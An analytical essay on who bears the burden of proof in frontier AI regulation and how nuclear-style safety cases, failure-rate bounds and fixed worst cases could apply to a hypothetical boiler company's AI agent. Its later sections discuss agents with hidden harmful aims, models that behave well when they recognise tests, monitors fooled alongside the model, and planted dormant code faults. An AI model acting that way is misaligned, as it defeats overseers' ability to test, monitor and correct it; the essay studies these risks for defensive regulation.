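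The word "imminent" could matter a great deal. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster of the listed size. A judge might reasonably hesitate to call that disaster imminent, since there is a 99 per cent chance that it won't happen this year. Yet the NRC's commissioners set the cut-off frequency for aircraft crashes at Skull Valley at one in a million per year, which is 10,000 times lower.

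The main competing bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which suggests that the risk must be near, even if the harm isn't. The commerce secretary could suspend a model with a provisional order after only a preliminary finding. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

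Both bills put the burden of proof on the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can be off while the dispute is decided, whereas under Anthropic's draft, as reported, it stays on until a judge agrees to suspend it. For a fast-moving danger, the weeks spent waiting for a decision could matter more than the standard of proof. Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the House bill.

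The House bill also comes closer to asking for proof of safety. Licensed private organisations would assess whether the very largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The threat of losing a licence is a clever way to make these organisations cautious, although they would be immune from most lawsuits.

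Neither bill is law. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) called Anthropic's text an early, private draft. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would leave stricter state laws in force.

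Other members of Congress want different defaults. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders, so the Hugging Face attack might not have counted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Their bill would require developers to stop even if no one had proved that a particular model was dangerous.

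### An agency, a standards body and a plan

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. He wants qualified third parties to test powerful models and the government to block or reverse a release if a model does not "meet high standards of safety". This seems to put the burden of proof on the developer, since an aircraft maker has to show that its design meets the standards. But his detailed list gives the government power to act if it determines that a model presents "unacceptable risks". Inconclusive tests would keep a model off the market under the first wording, but probably not under the second. Amodei doesn't say which he means, though the bill his company later drafted is closer to the second.

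In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. AI companies would fund it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would then choose which dangers to test for, and an inconclusive result would presumably count against the developer. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea and that Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year. Congress has not made the tests compulsory.

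On 10 November 2026, Australia announced a plan to regulate AI developers and published recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents had got into a government health website. Developers would have to keep their systems secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has published no draft law, start date or definition of a "serious risk". It is therefore not yet known who would win a case if the evidence were inconclusive.

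| Law or proposal | Must the developer show safety first? | Who chooses the dangers? | Who can stop a release? | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but it must assess and reduce risks | The developer, with topics from the EU's code if it signs | European Commission | The model probably stays available; poor assessment can bring a fine |
| California SB 53 | No | The developer, within a legal definition | No state official under this law | The model stays available |
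| New York RAISE Act | No | The developer, within a legal definition | No state official under this law | The model stays available |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | The developer, within a legal definition | No state official under this law | The model stays available |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | No | Congress lists them; the developer sets thresholds | Commerce secretary | The model can be off for up to 45 days, then returns |
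| Anthropic's draft bill | No | Congress would list three | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The model stays available |
| Amodei's agency | Unclear | Government would list four | The government | Unclear |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not at first; later it must pass tests | The standards body | At first nobody; later, failing the tests would bar release in the US | Later, the developer probably loses |
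| Australia's plan | Not stated | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026 six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force. Companies can also change their own policies. Anthropic's earlier policy was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) now includes separate recommendations for the whole industry. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic should at least try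 very hard to do what it says everyone should have to do. Anthropic's position is understandable if a pause would only hand the lead to a less careful rival, but then its promise depends on what its rivals do, whereas a law could bind them all.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that AI developers should bear the burden of proving safety. Tests can easily miss problems, and governments may not develop the expertise to find them in time. The developer has the training records, the internal incident reports and the unreleased model. If the government must prove that a model is dangerous, the developer has little reason to run tests that might reveal the danger.

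Amodei acknowledges an old objection to regulation, that officials often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. This is a good objection to letting officials design AI systems, but it seems to support placing the burden of proof on developers, because finding a flaw in someone else's argument takes less information than building a case from nothing. The regulator still needs people who can find the flaw, and the NRC's staff missed the one at Skull Valley.

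Supporters also argue that some mistakes can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and no judge can recall them. The argument is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did overnight with Fable 5. But switching a model off can't prevent harm that happens before anyone notices.

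The best version of opponents' complaint about unprovable negatives comes from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Safety depends on who uses the model and in what context, so no test of the model alone can show that nobody will misuse it.

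Supporters can answer that a developer who controls access can describe the use and setting its safety case covers. But AI developers mostly have no cut-off or set accident to plan for, so a developer told to prove safety could reasonably ask how much proof is enough.

A second complaint is that strict rules protect large firms. The magazine Reason argued in 2025 that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got the regulation he wanted. This is plausible, because a safety case that cost $20 million, for example, would add only 0.2 per cent to a $10 billion development budget but 20 per cent to a $100 million one.

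Amodei would exempt smaller companies, as California and New York do. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the work. Exemptions based on revenue can also exempt a company that should be covered. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a framework only if it had both spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. A laboratory with vast funding and nothing to sell would not have to publish one, although the commerce secretary could still suspend its models. A threshold based on spending or capability would match the danger better.

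Opponents also point to lost benefits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the industry group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and concerns conflicting state laws, so it is weak evidence about the cost of proving safety. Drug regulation better illustrates how requiring proof can delay benefits. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates won't work.

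How much delay is worth accepting depends mainly on one number. Suppose a new model would bring its users $1 billion of benefit a month, and a safety review takes three months. The review costs $3 billion. If it might prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, it pays for itself when it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than

$3 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million will find the review absurd, and someone who puts it at 5 per cent may find it cheap. Both sides can accept the sum and still disagree completely, because nobody has a record of such catastrophes from which to estimate the chance.

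The strongest reason to put the burden on the government is political. After the Fable 5 shutdown, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials could now use export controls "against any lab, model or company that becomes inconvenient". Officials would find that much harder if they had to persuade a judge. But a company can have its case heard by an independent judge and still bear the burden of proof, as the applicant did at Skull Valley. An AI developer refused permission to release a model could ask a court to check whether the regulator had applied its published standard fairly.

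## Could licensing rules for accident selection work for AI?

A regulator that wanted AI developers to prove their systems are safe would have to publish what counts as proof. Nuclear regulators did this by setting fixed worst cases, frequency cut-offs and criteria for excluding scenarios. All three could help with AI, but for different risks.

A hypothetical company makes internet-connected boilers and has 500,000 of them in people's homes. It wants to use an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent would read the company's email, pay its suppliers and write software for the boilers. The company rents the model from a developer, which keeps the weights on its own computers.

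### Three fixed worst cases

Under the EPA's rule for chemical plants, the owner assumes that a vessel empties in ten minutes and doesn't have to explain how that could happen. An AI regulator could likewise require an analysis that starts from a bad condition, whatever its cause.

| Assumed condition | Harm it covers | Protection the analyst may still count | Harm it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
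| A thief has the weights | Anything the thief can do after stripping out the safeguards | Limits of the model itself, and defences elsewhere in society | Harm that needs access to the company's own systems |
| The model's safeguards have failed | Misuse by anyone who can give the model instructions | Limits on what the agent can reach or spend | Copies running outside the company |
| The model has harmful aims | Deliberate sabotage, however the aims arose | Controls that the model can't defeat | Some honest mistakes |

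The harshest of these is to assume that someone will steal the model's weights. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two arguments a developer might make. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do serious harm but relies on restrictions to prevent it, and assumes that nobody will steal the weights. In an intrinsic argument, the developer claims that the model could not do serious harm however anyone modified or used it. A regulator that assumed theft would reject every control argument, so the developer of a dangerous model could make neither argument. The American distance formula of 1948 was similarly strict, since it gave reactors no credit for having a containment. A regulator might do better to use the theft assumption to decide how well a developer must guard its weights.

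A regulator that assumes safeguards fail has to say how many. An agent with no working safeguards, including limits on its access, could do anything the company's computers can do. The single-failure criterion for reactors suggests a compromise, which is to assume the failure of the one safeguard whose loss would be worst, along with everything else the same cause would disable. If the boiler company monitors the agent with a second copy of the same model, a trick that fools one copy may well fool the other, so the analyst should assume that both fail.

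DeepMind used the third assumption in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its advantage is that nobody has to explain where the harmful aims came from. Whether the assumption also covers accidents depends on the controls. A saboteur could do deliberately anything that a careless agent does by mistake, but a monitor that looks for signs of bad intent in a model's reasoning could stop the saboteur and miss an honest mistake.

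An analyst who assumes any of these conditions still has to decide how much harm could follow. In a reactor, the amount of radioactive material in the core limits how much an accident can release. By the figures in TID-14844, Dresden's core held about 16 million curies of iodine-131. Engineers disputed what fraction would escape, but they could agree on the total. An AI model has no comparable quantity that limits the harm it could cause. A well-funded terrorist group might do far more harm than a teenager with the same weights, and a thief can run as many copies as the available computers allow.

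Training compute and perplexity are possible substitutes, but nobody has a formula that converts them into deaths or money the way TID-14844 converted curies into a dose. Touzet and colleagues similarly treat capability test scores as an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself.

An agent's permissions are much easier to count. Suppose the boiler company's bank lets the agent pay out at most £50,000 a day, and an accountant checks the payments every 30 days. The agent can misdirect at most £1.5 million before the accountant checks, whether a criminal has tricked it, it has harmful aims, or it has misread an invoice. A fixed worst case therefore suits a particular use of a model better than the model itself. This fits *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a general-purpose model can't produce harm on its own and that the safety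 case should cover the whole system around it.

Touzet and colleagues think a finite list of design basis accidents is "unworkable" for advanced AI. They give three reasons:

- general-purpose models can behave in too many ways, some of them unforeseen;
- models can find ways around safety rules;
- nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as loss of control.

These are good reasons to distrust a list of causes, but they count for less against an assumed condition, which doesn't need one. If models can get around safety rules, for example, a regulator has more reason to make developers assume that a safeguard has failed. The third reason is harder to answer, because an analyst who can't test a loss of control has little idea how far the harm would spread.

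### How many clean trials would a cut-off need?

To use a frequency cut-off, a developer needs evidence about failure rates, and the simplest evidence is a run of tests without a failure. The rule of thumb for clean records applies to tasks as well as years. After n independent trials without a failure, the developer can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to work published in 1934.

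A developer that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10 million tasks therefore needs about 30 million trials without a failure. Automated testing might make that possible, but a popular agent might do a million tasks a day, and at that rate it would fail about once every ten days. The NRC's cut-off of 1 in 10 million for aircraft crashing into a reactor is a probability per year. To show that the agent's chance of any failure in a year met that cut-off, the developer would need 30 million years of testing without a failure, at a million tasks a day.

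Real test suites are far smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines several, including AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Even a perfect score on AdvBench would show only that a model complies with fewer than about 1 in 170 such requests. If the model received 10,000 of them a day, nearly 60 could still succeed each day.

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, doesn't dismiss such tests. If a model with a serious problem would fail 1 per cent of the time, requiring 299 prompts without a failure keeps the chance of wrongly passing it below 5 per cent. The tests help little when the harm is rare. By Kaur's formula, even 100,000 prompts without harm would barely distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 from a rate half as high, because they would lower the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by only about 40 per cent.

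Better tests can help more than extra ones. If a team of attackers would break a dangerous model nine times out of ten but a safe model only once in ten, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. But these success rates are hard to know. Kaur offers them as an illustration, and a team could measure its own only by practising on models it already knew to be dangerous or safe.

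### When the assumptions break

The 3/n rule requires independent trials that resemble real use, but attackers don't choose tasks at random. If one wording in 10 million makes the boiler company's agent pay a false invoice, random tests will probably miss it, but a criminal who finds that wording can use it every day and sell it to others.

The agent must also stay the same. At a million trials a day, 30 million trials take a month, so a developer that updates its model monthly would finish testing each version just as it replaced it. Lee and colleagues point out that a company renting a model may not control the updates or receive notice of them.

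A model that recognises tests could behave well in all 30 million trials and badly afterwards. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can rule out an adversary that imitates a normal system until approval, if the approval is irrevocable and nobody inspects the system afterwards. A regulator can't solve this by requiring more trials, but it can monitor the system after licensing it and retain the power to withdraw the licence.

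Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes a more basic objection. Electronic parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software fails because of design flaws, which cause the same failure whenever the right conditions arise. On this view, the boiler company can't simply adopt a failure rate the developer measured elsewhere, because its invoices and customers may trigger different flaws.

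A developer can multiply the failure rates of several safeguards to reach a very low rate only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose it tests a filter and a monitor 15 million times each, and neither ever misses. The upper bound for each failure rate is 1 in 5 million, and multiplying the two gives 1 in 25 trillion. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a 2020 result that doesn't need the assumption of independence. Applying that result here means adding the two sets of trials together, which gives 3 ÷ 30 million, or 1 in 10 million. Assuming independence therefore lowers the developer's answer by a factor of 2.5 million.

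### Estimating the chance of a surprise

Kaplan and Garrick put the scenarios nobody has listed into an "other" category. AI developers can estimate this category better than reactor owners can, because an agent fails often enough in testing to show a pattern. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, there are probably others that haven't been seen yet.

The mathematician I. J. Good published a way to measure this in 1953, now called the Good–Turing estimate. The chance that the next trial brings something new is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. Suppose the boiler company runs 50,000 test tasks and sees 25 kinds of failure once each. The chance of a new kind on the next task is then about

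25 ÷ 50,000 = 1 in 2,000

An agent doing 2,000 tasks a day would at first surprise the company about once a day.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to deciding when to stop testing. A developer that checks an ordinary confidence bound every day and stops when the result looks good will mislead itself, because each check is another opportunity to get a good result by luck. The paper's method gives an upper bound that remains valid no matter when the developer stops. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than simpler methods based on Good–Turing.

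Li and colleagues let the developer define what counts as a new failure, and one useful definition is a failure that none of the existing fixes would prevent. A reviewer can then partly check the completeness argument, which is usually a matter of opinion. But the method doesn't measure severity, and an unseen failure could be a misspelt name or a deleted database. The basic version also assumes that test tasks are independent and come from the same mix as real ones. The extended version allows for a difference between the two mixes if that difference is known, but a developer doesn't know what an attacker will try.

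A regulator could reasonably use a frequency cut-off for common accidental failures, such as paying an invoice twice, but it shouldn't let a developer use one to exclude attacks or sabotage from the safety case.

### Risk assessment without failure rates

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to keep the rigor of the nuclear method without relying on component failure rates. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers. An AI system may also develop new ways of failing.

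The assessor instead goes through the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its setting allows it to do, looking for hazards near each one. The boiler company's agent can write code, knows how boilers work and can change their software, so it might shut down the heating. The assessor traces this forwards, from a bad update to cold homes and deaths among frail people, and backwards, from such deaths to everything that could cut off the heating. Each path then gets a band for likelihood and a band for severity, with the reasons written down. Touzet and colleagues report that the likelihood can come from a product:

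P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Bands reflect uncertainty better than exact figures do, but they can be very wide. If each of the three factors could be ten times too high or too low, their product could lie anywhere in a millionfold range. An assessor can still use such a wide band to decide which risks to study first, but it would be a poor basis for dropping a catastrophe from the analysis, because a small change in judgement could move the answer across any cut-off.

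Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, want to combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements. In one version of their proposal, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. For the most severe harms, developers would have to prove that the harm can't happen, not just estimate its probability.

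Airliner and submarine certification show how deterministic requirements work. An airliner must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely engines fail. To certify that a submarine can keep out water, the US Navy accepts only evidence that someone can verify, which excludes probabilistic estimates. Engineers have used such estimates for new equipment with no track record, including lithium-ion batteries.

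Touzet and colleagues concede that nobody can supply the proofs for today's models, because developers train them instead of designing their internal logic. They call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until that research succeeds, a regulator that insisted on proof would in effect ban the most capable models. They also say the probability of some harms "must" be zero. This goes further than nuclear practice, which treats even the bursting of a reactor vessel as extremely unlikely rather than impossible.

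A more practical version would apply the deterministic requirements to the equipment around the model. Nobody can prove that the agent will never try to steal money, but the company can show that the bank will refuse any payment above £50,000. Similarly, the airliner rule requires the aircraft to be able to climb even if an engine fails.

### Leaving out scenarios for one agent

The boiler company will also want to leave out some scenarios. The four grounds for doing so with nuclear plants and packages all apply to its agent, but they need different evidence.

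**Physical impossibility.** The company says the agent can't open the factory's main gas valve because the valve has a hand wheel and no motor. An inspector can confirm this by looking at the valve and the pipes around it. But the claim covers only what the agent can do directly. The agent could still email a worker and ask them to open the valve. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends separate arguments for a model that misbehaves and for a person inside the company who misuses it. The boiler company should also consider the model and the person acting together.

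The company could use statistics to justify leaving duplicate payments out of the accidents it analyzes. If it has records of 300,000 payments with no duplicates, it can exclude a rate above about 1 in 100,000. The records must come from the same version of the agent doing the same kind of work, and someone must have checked them well enough to notice a duplicate. The records can't be used to rule out fraud, because a fraudster would choose an invoice unlike the ones in them.

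**An engineered feature.** The company says the agent can't change a supplier's bank details, because two employees must approve every change on a system the agent can't use. A written policy isn't enough evidence, so the company should produce the access settings, a record of changes to them, and the results of attempts to break in. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a similar example, in which a robot company uses a coding agent. One claim in the example is that the agent can't alter the safety case or its review, and that the company enforces and monitors this exclusion instead of merely asserting it.

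Such features can easily be missing in practice. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes attempts to break into two agent systems, both of which let agents run any code with excessive privileges, read and write files without restriction, and connect to outside networks. Outsiders often can't check whether a system has these features. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), documents describe an isolated environment for only 9 of 30 agents, and developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30.

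**A bounding case.** The company analyses one theft, in which the agent sends a criminal the full £50,000 every day until the accountant notices. It can then leave out hundreds of kinds of fraud that would cost less. It must show that the bank enforces the limit and that the agent can't interfere with the accountant's check. It must also look for harm that doesn't come from a payment, since an agent that failed to pay the supplier of a safety valve might cause more damage than the theft.

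### Hazards nobody knew about in advance

All four grounds apply only to scenarios that someone has thought of. Lee and colleagues offer a "discovery-driven" pattern for hazards that appear only in testing. The developer begins with a limited claim, such as that the agent is safe for certain tasks under certain controls, and shows that the controls work. For each hazard that testing reveals, the developer explains the cause and shows that a fix removes it. The developer then measures how often the problem still occurs and compares the rate with a threshold. The search for hazards continues after release, and monitoring results can reopen the argument.

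This is a sensible way to organise testing, and a developer could use the bound from Li and colleagues to show how much the search might have missed. But the pattern lets a developer start with an incomplete list, so it needs strong limits on what the agent can do in the meantime. Lee and colleagues also didn't use this pattern in their case study of an AI system that helps assess bids for government contracts. They used a different one to compare the system with human reviewers.

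Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, object more generally to how AI researchers use safety cases. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design. They identify hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the others, record the remaining risk and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. Researchers on frontier AI have mostly written arguments about finished models, which amount to saying that the tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

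The criticism matters because AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in dangerous industries. If researchers adopt the name without the process, they can't rely on the track record of safety cases in those industries. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that this record is itself thin.

The strongest reply is that developers train a model to predict text and only afterwards find out what it can do. An engineer, by contrast, writes a specification for a boiler and can ask how each part might cause the boiler to violate it. Lee and colleagues therefore call a full list of hazards before operation "infeasible" for AI. On this view, that is why researchers start with the finished model.

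The reply rebuts the demand for a complete early list, but not the rest of the criticism. A developer still makes safety decisions before it knows everything the model can do. For example, it can leave information about weapons out of the training data, set conditions for stopping, and keep a log that assigns each new hazard to a named person. Feakins and colleagues suggest such measures and accept that some mathematical methods will be hard to apply to large models. The reply is also much weaker for the boiler company, which designs the agent's permissions, checks and payment limits itself and can follow the older process for all of them.

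Feakins and colleagues would probably dislike a licensing rule with fixed scenarios. They criticise a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into standards, because they think a safety case should fit its particular system. But nuclear regulators require both fixed scenarios and analysis of the particular system. An applicant must show that its plant would survive a large pipe break, and must also look for hazards specific to that plant. Without any fixed scenarios, a company could write a thoughtful safety case that omitted the accident it would find most expensive to prevent.

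### An illustrative licensing rule

The following rule for the boiler company is only an illustration. No regulator has proposed it, and the numbers are invented.

1. **Scope.** The licence covers one version of the model, with a fixed list of tools, permissions and tasks. The company must describe the whole system and the people around it, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends.
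2. **Required scenarios.** The company must analyse an outsider who controls every instruction the agent receives, an agent that hides harmful aims until after approval, an employee who helps the agent do harm, and an honest mistake that passes the routine checks. In each scenario, the most important safeguard also fails, together with anything that shares a cause with it.
3. **Limit.** No required scenario may lead to a death or serious injury, or to losses above £2 million.
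4. **Exclusions.** The company may leave out any other scenario on one of the four grounds, after grouping similar scenarios together. It may not use a frequency estimate to exclude a deliberate act.
5. **Burden.** The company must persuade the regulator. Anyone who says a scenario is missing must first produce a repeatable failure, an incident at a similar system, or a credible path through the agent's permissions. If the evidence is inconclusive, the agent doesn't get the permission on which the scenario depends.
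6. **Reopening.** The regulator reopens the case after a change of model, tool or permission, a serious failure of a new kind, a successful attack on the same model elsewhere, or evidence that the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. The agent loses the affected permission during the review.

Theft of the weights would belong in a separate licence for the developer, because the boiler company can't guard them.

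Under this rule, the company's payment system would fail with monthly checks. The agent could steal £1.5 million between checks, which is within the limit, but if the accountant misses one check, the theft lasts 60 days and costs £3 million. With weekly checks, a missed check means 14 days and £700,000, so the system passes. But if one piece of software performs every check, a single fault could disable them all, and the company would need a second method.

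The fifth part makes the burden of proof easier for the company to accept. Unlike a reactor, which can't run without its cooling system, an agent can start work without access to the bank, so the regulator can respond to doubt by withholding one permission instead of refusing the whole licence.

The rule is weakest in its treatment of software the agent writes. The company could send each update to 1,000 boilers and wait a week before sending it to the other 499,000, which would catch many honest mistakes. But an agent with harmful aims could write a fault that stays inactive during that week and takes effect on a cold night in January, when every boiler has the update. No spending limit would contain the damage.

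The safety case would then depend entirely on whether the code reviewers could find the fault. The company could test them by planting faults in the code. If it planted 300 and the reviewers found them all, it could claim with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 100 faults like these. An agent that was trying to deceive the reviewers might hide its faults better. The regulator would have to either trust the reviewers anyway or forbid the agent to write boiler software, which may be the main reason the company wanted the agent.
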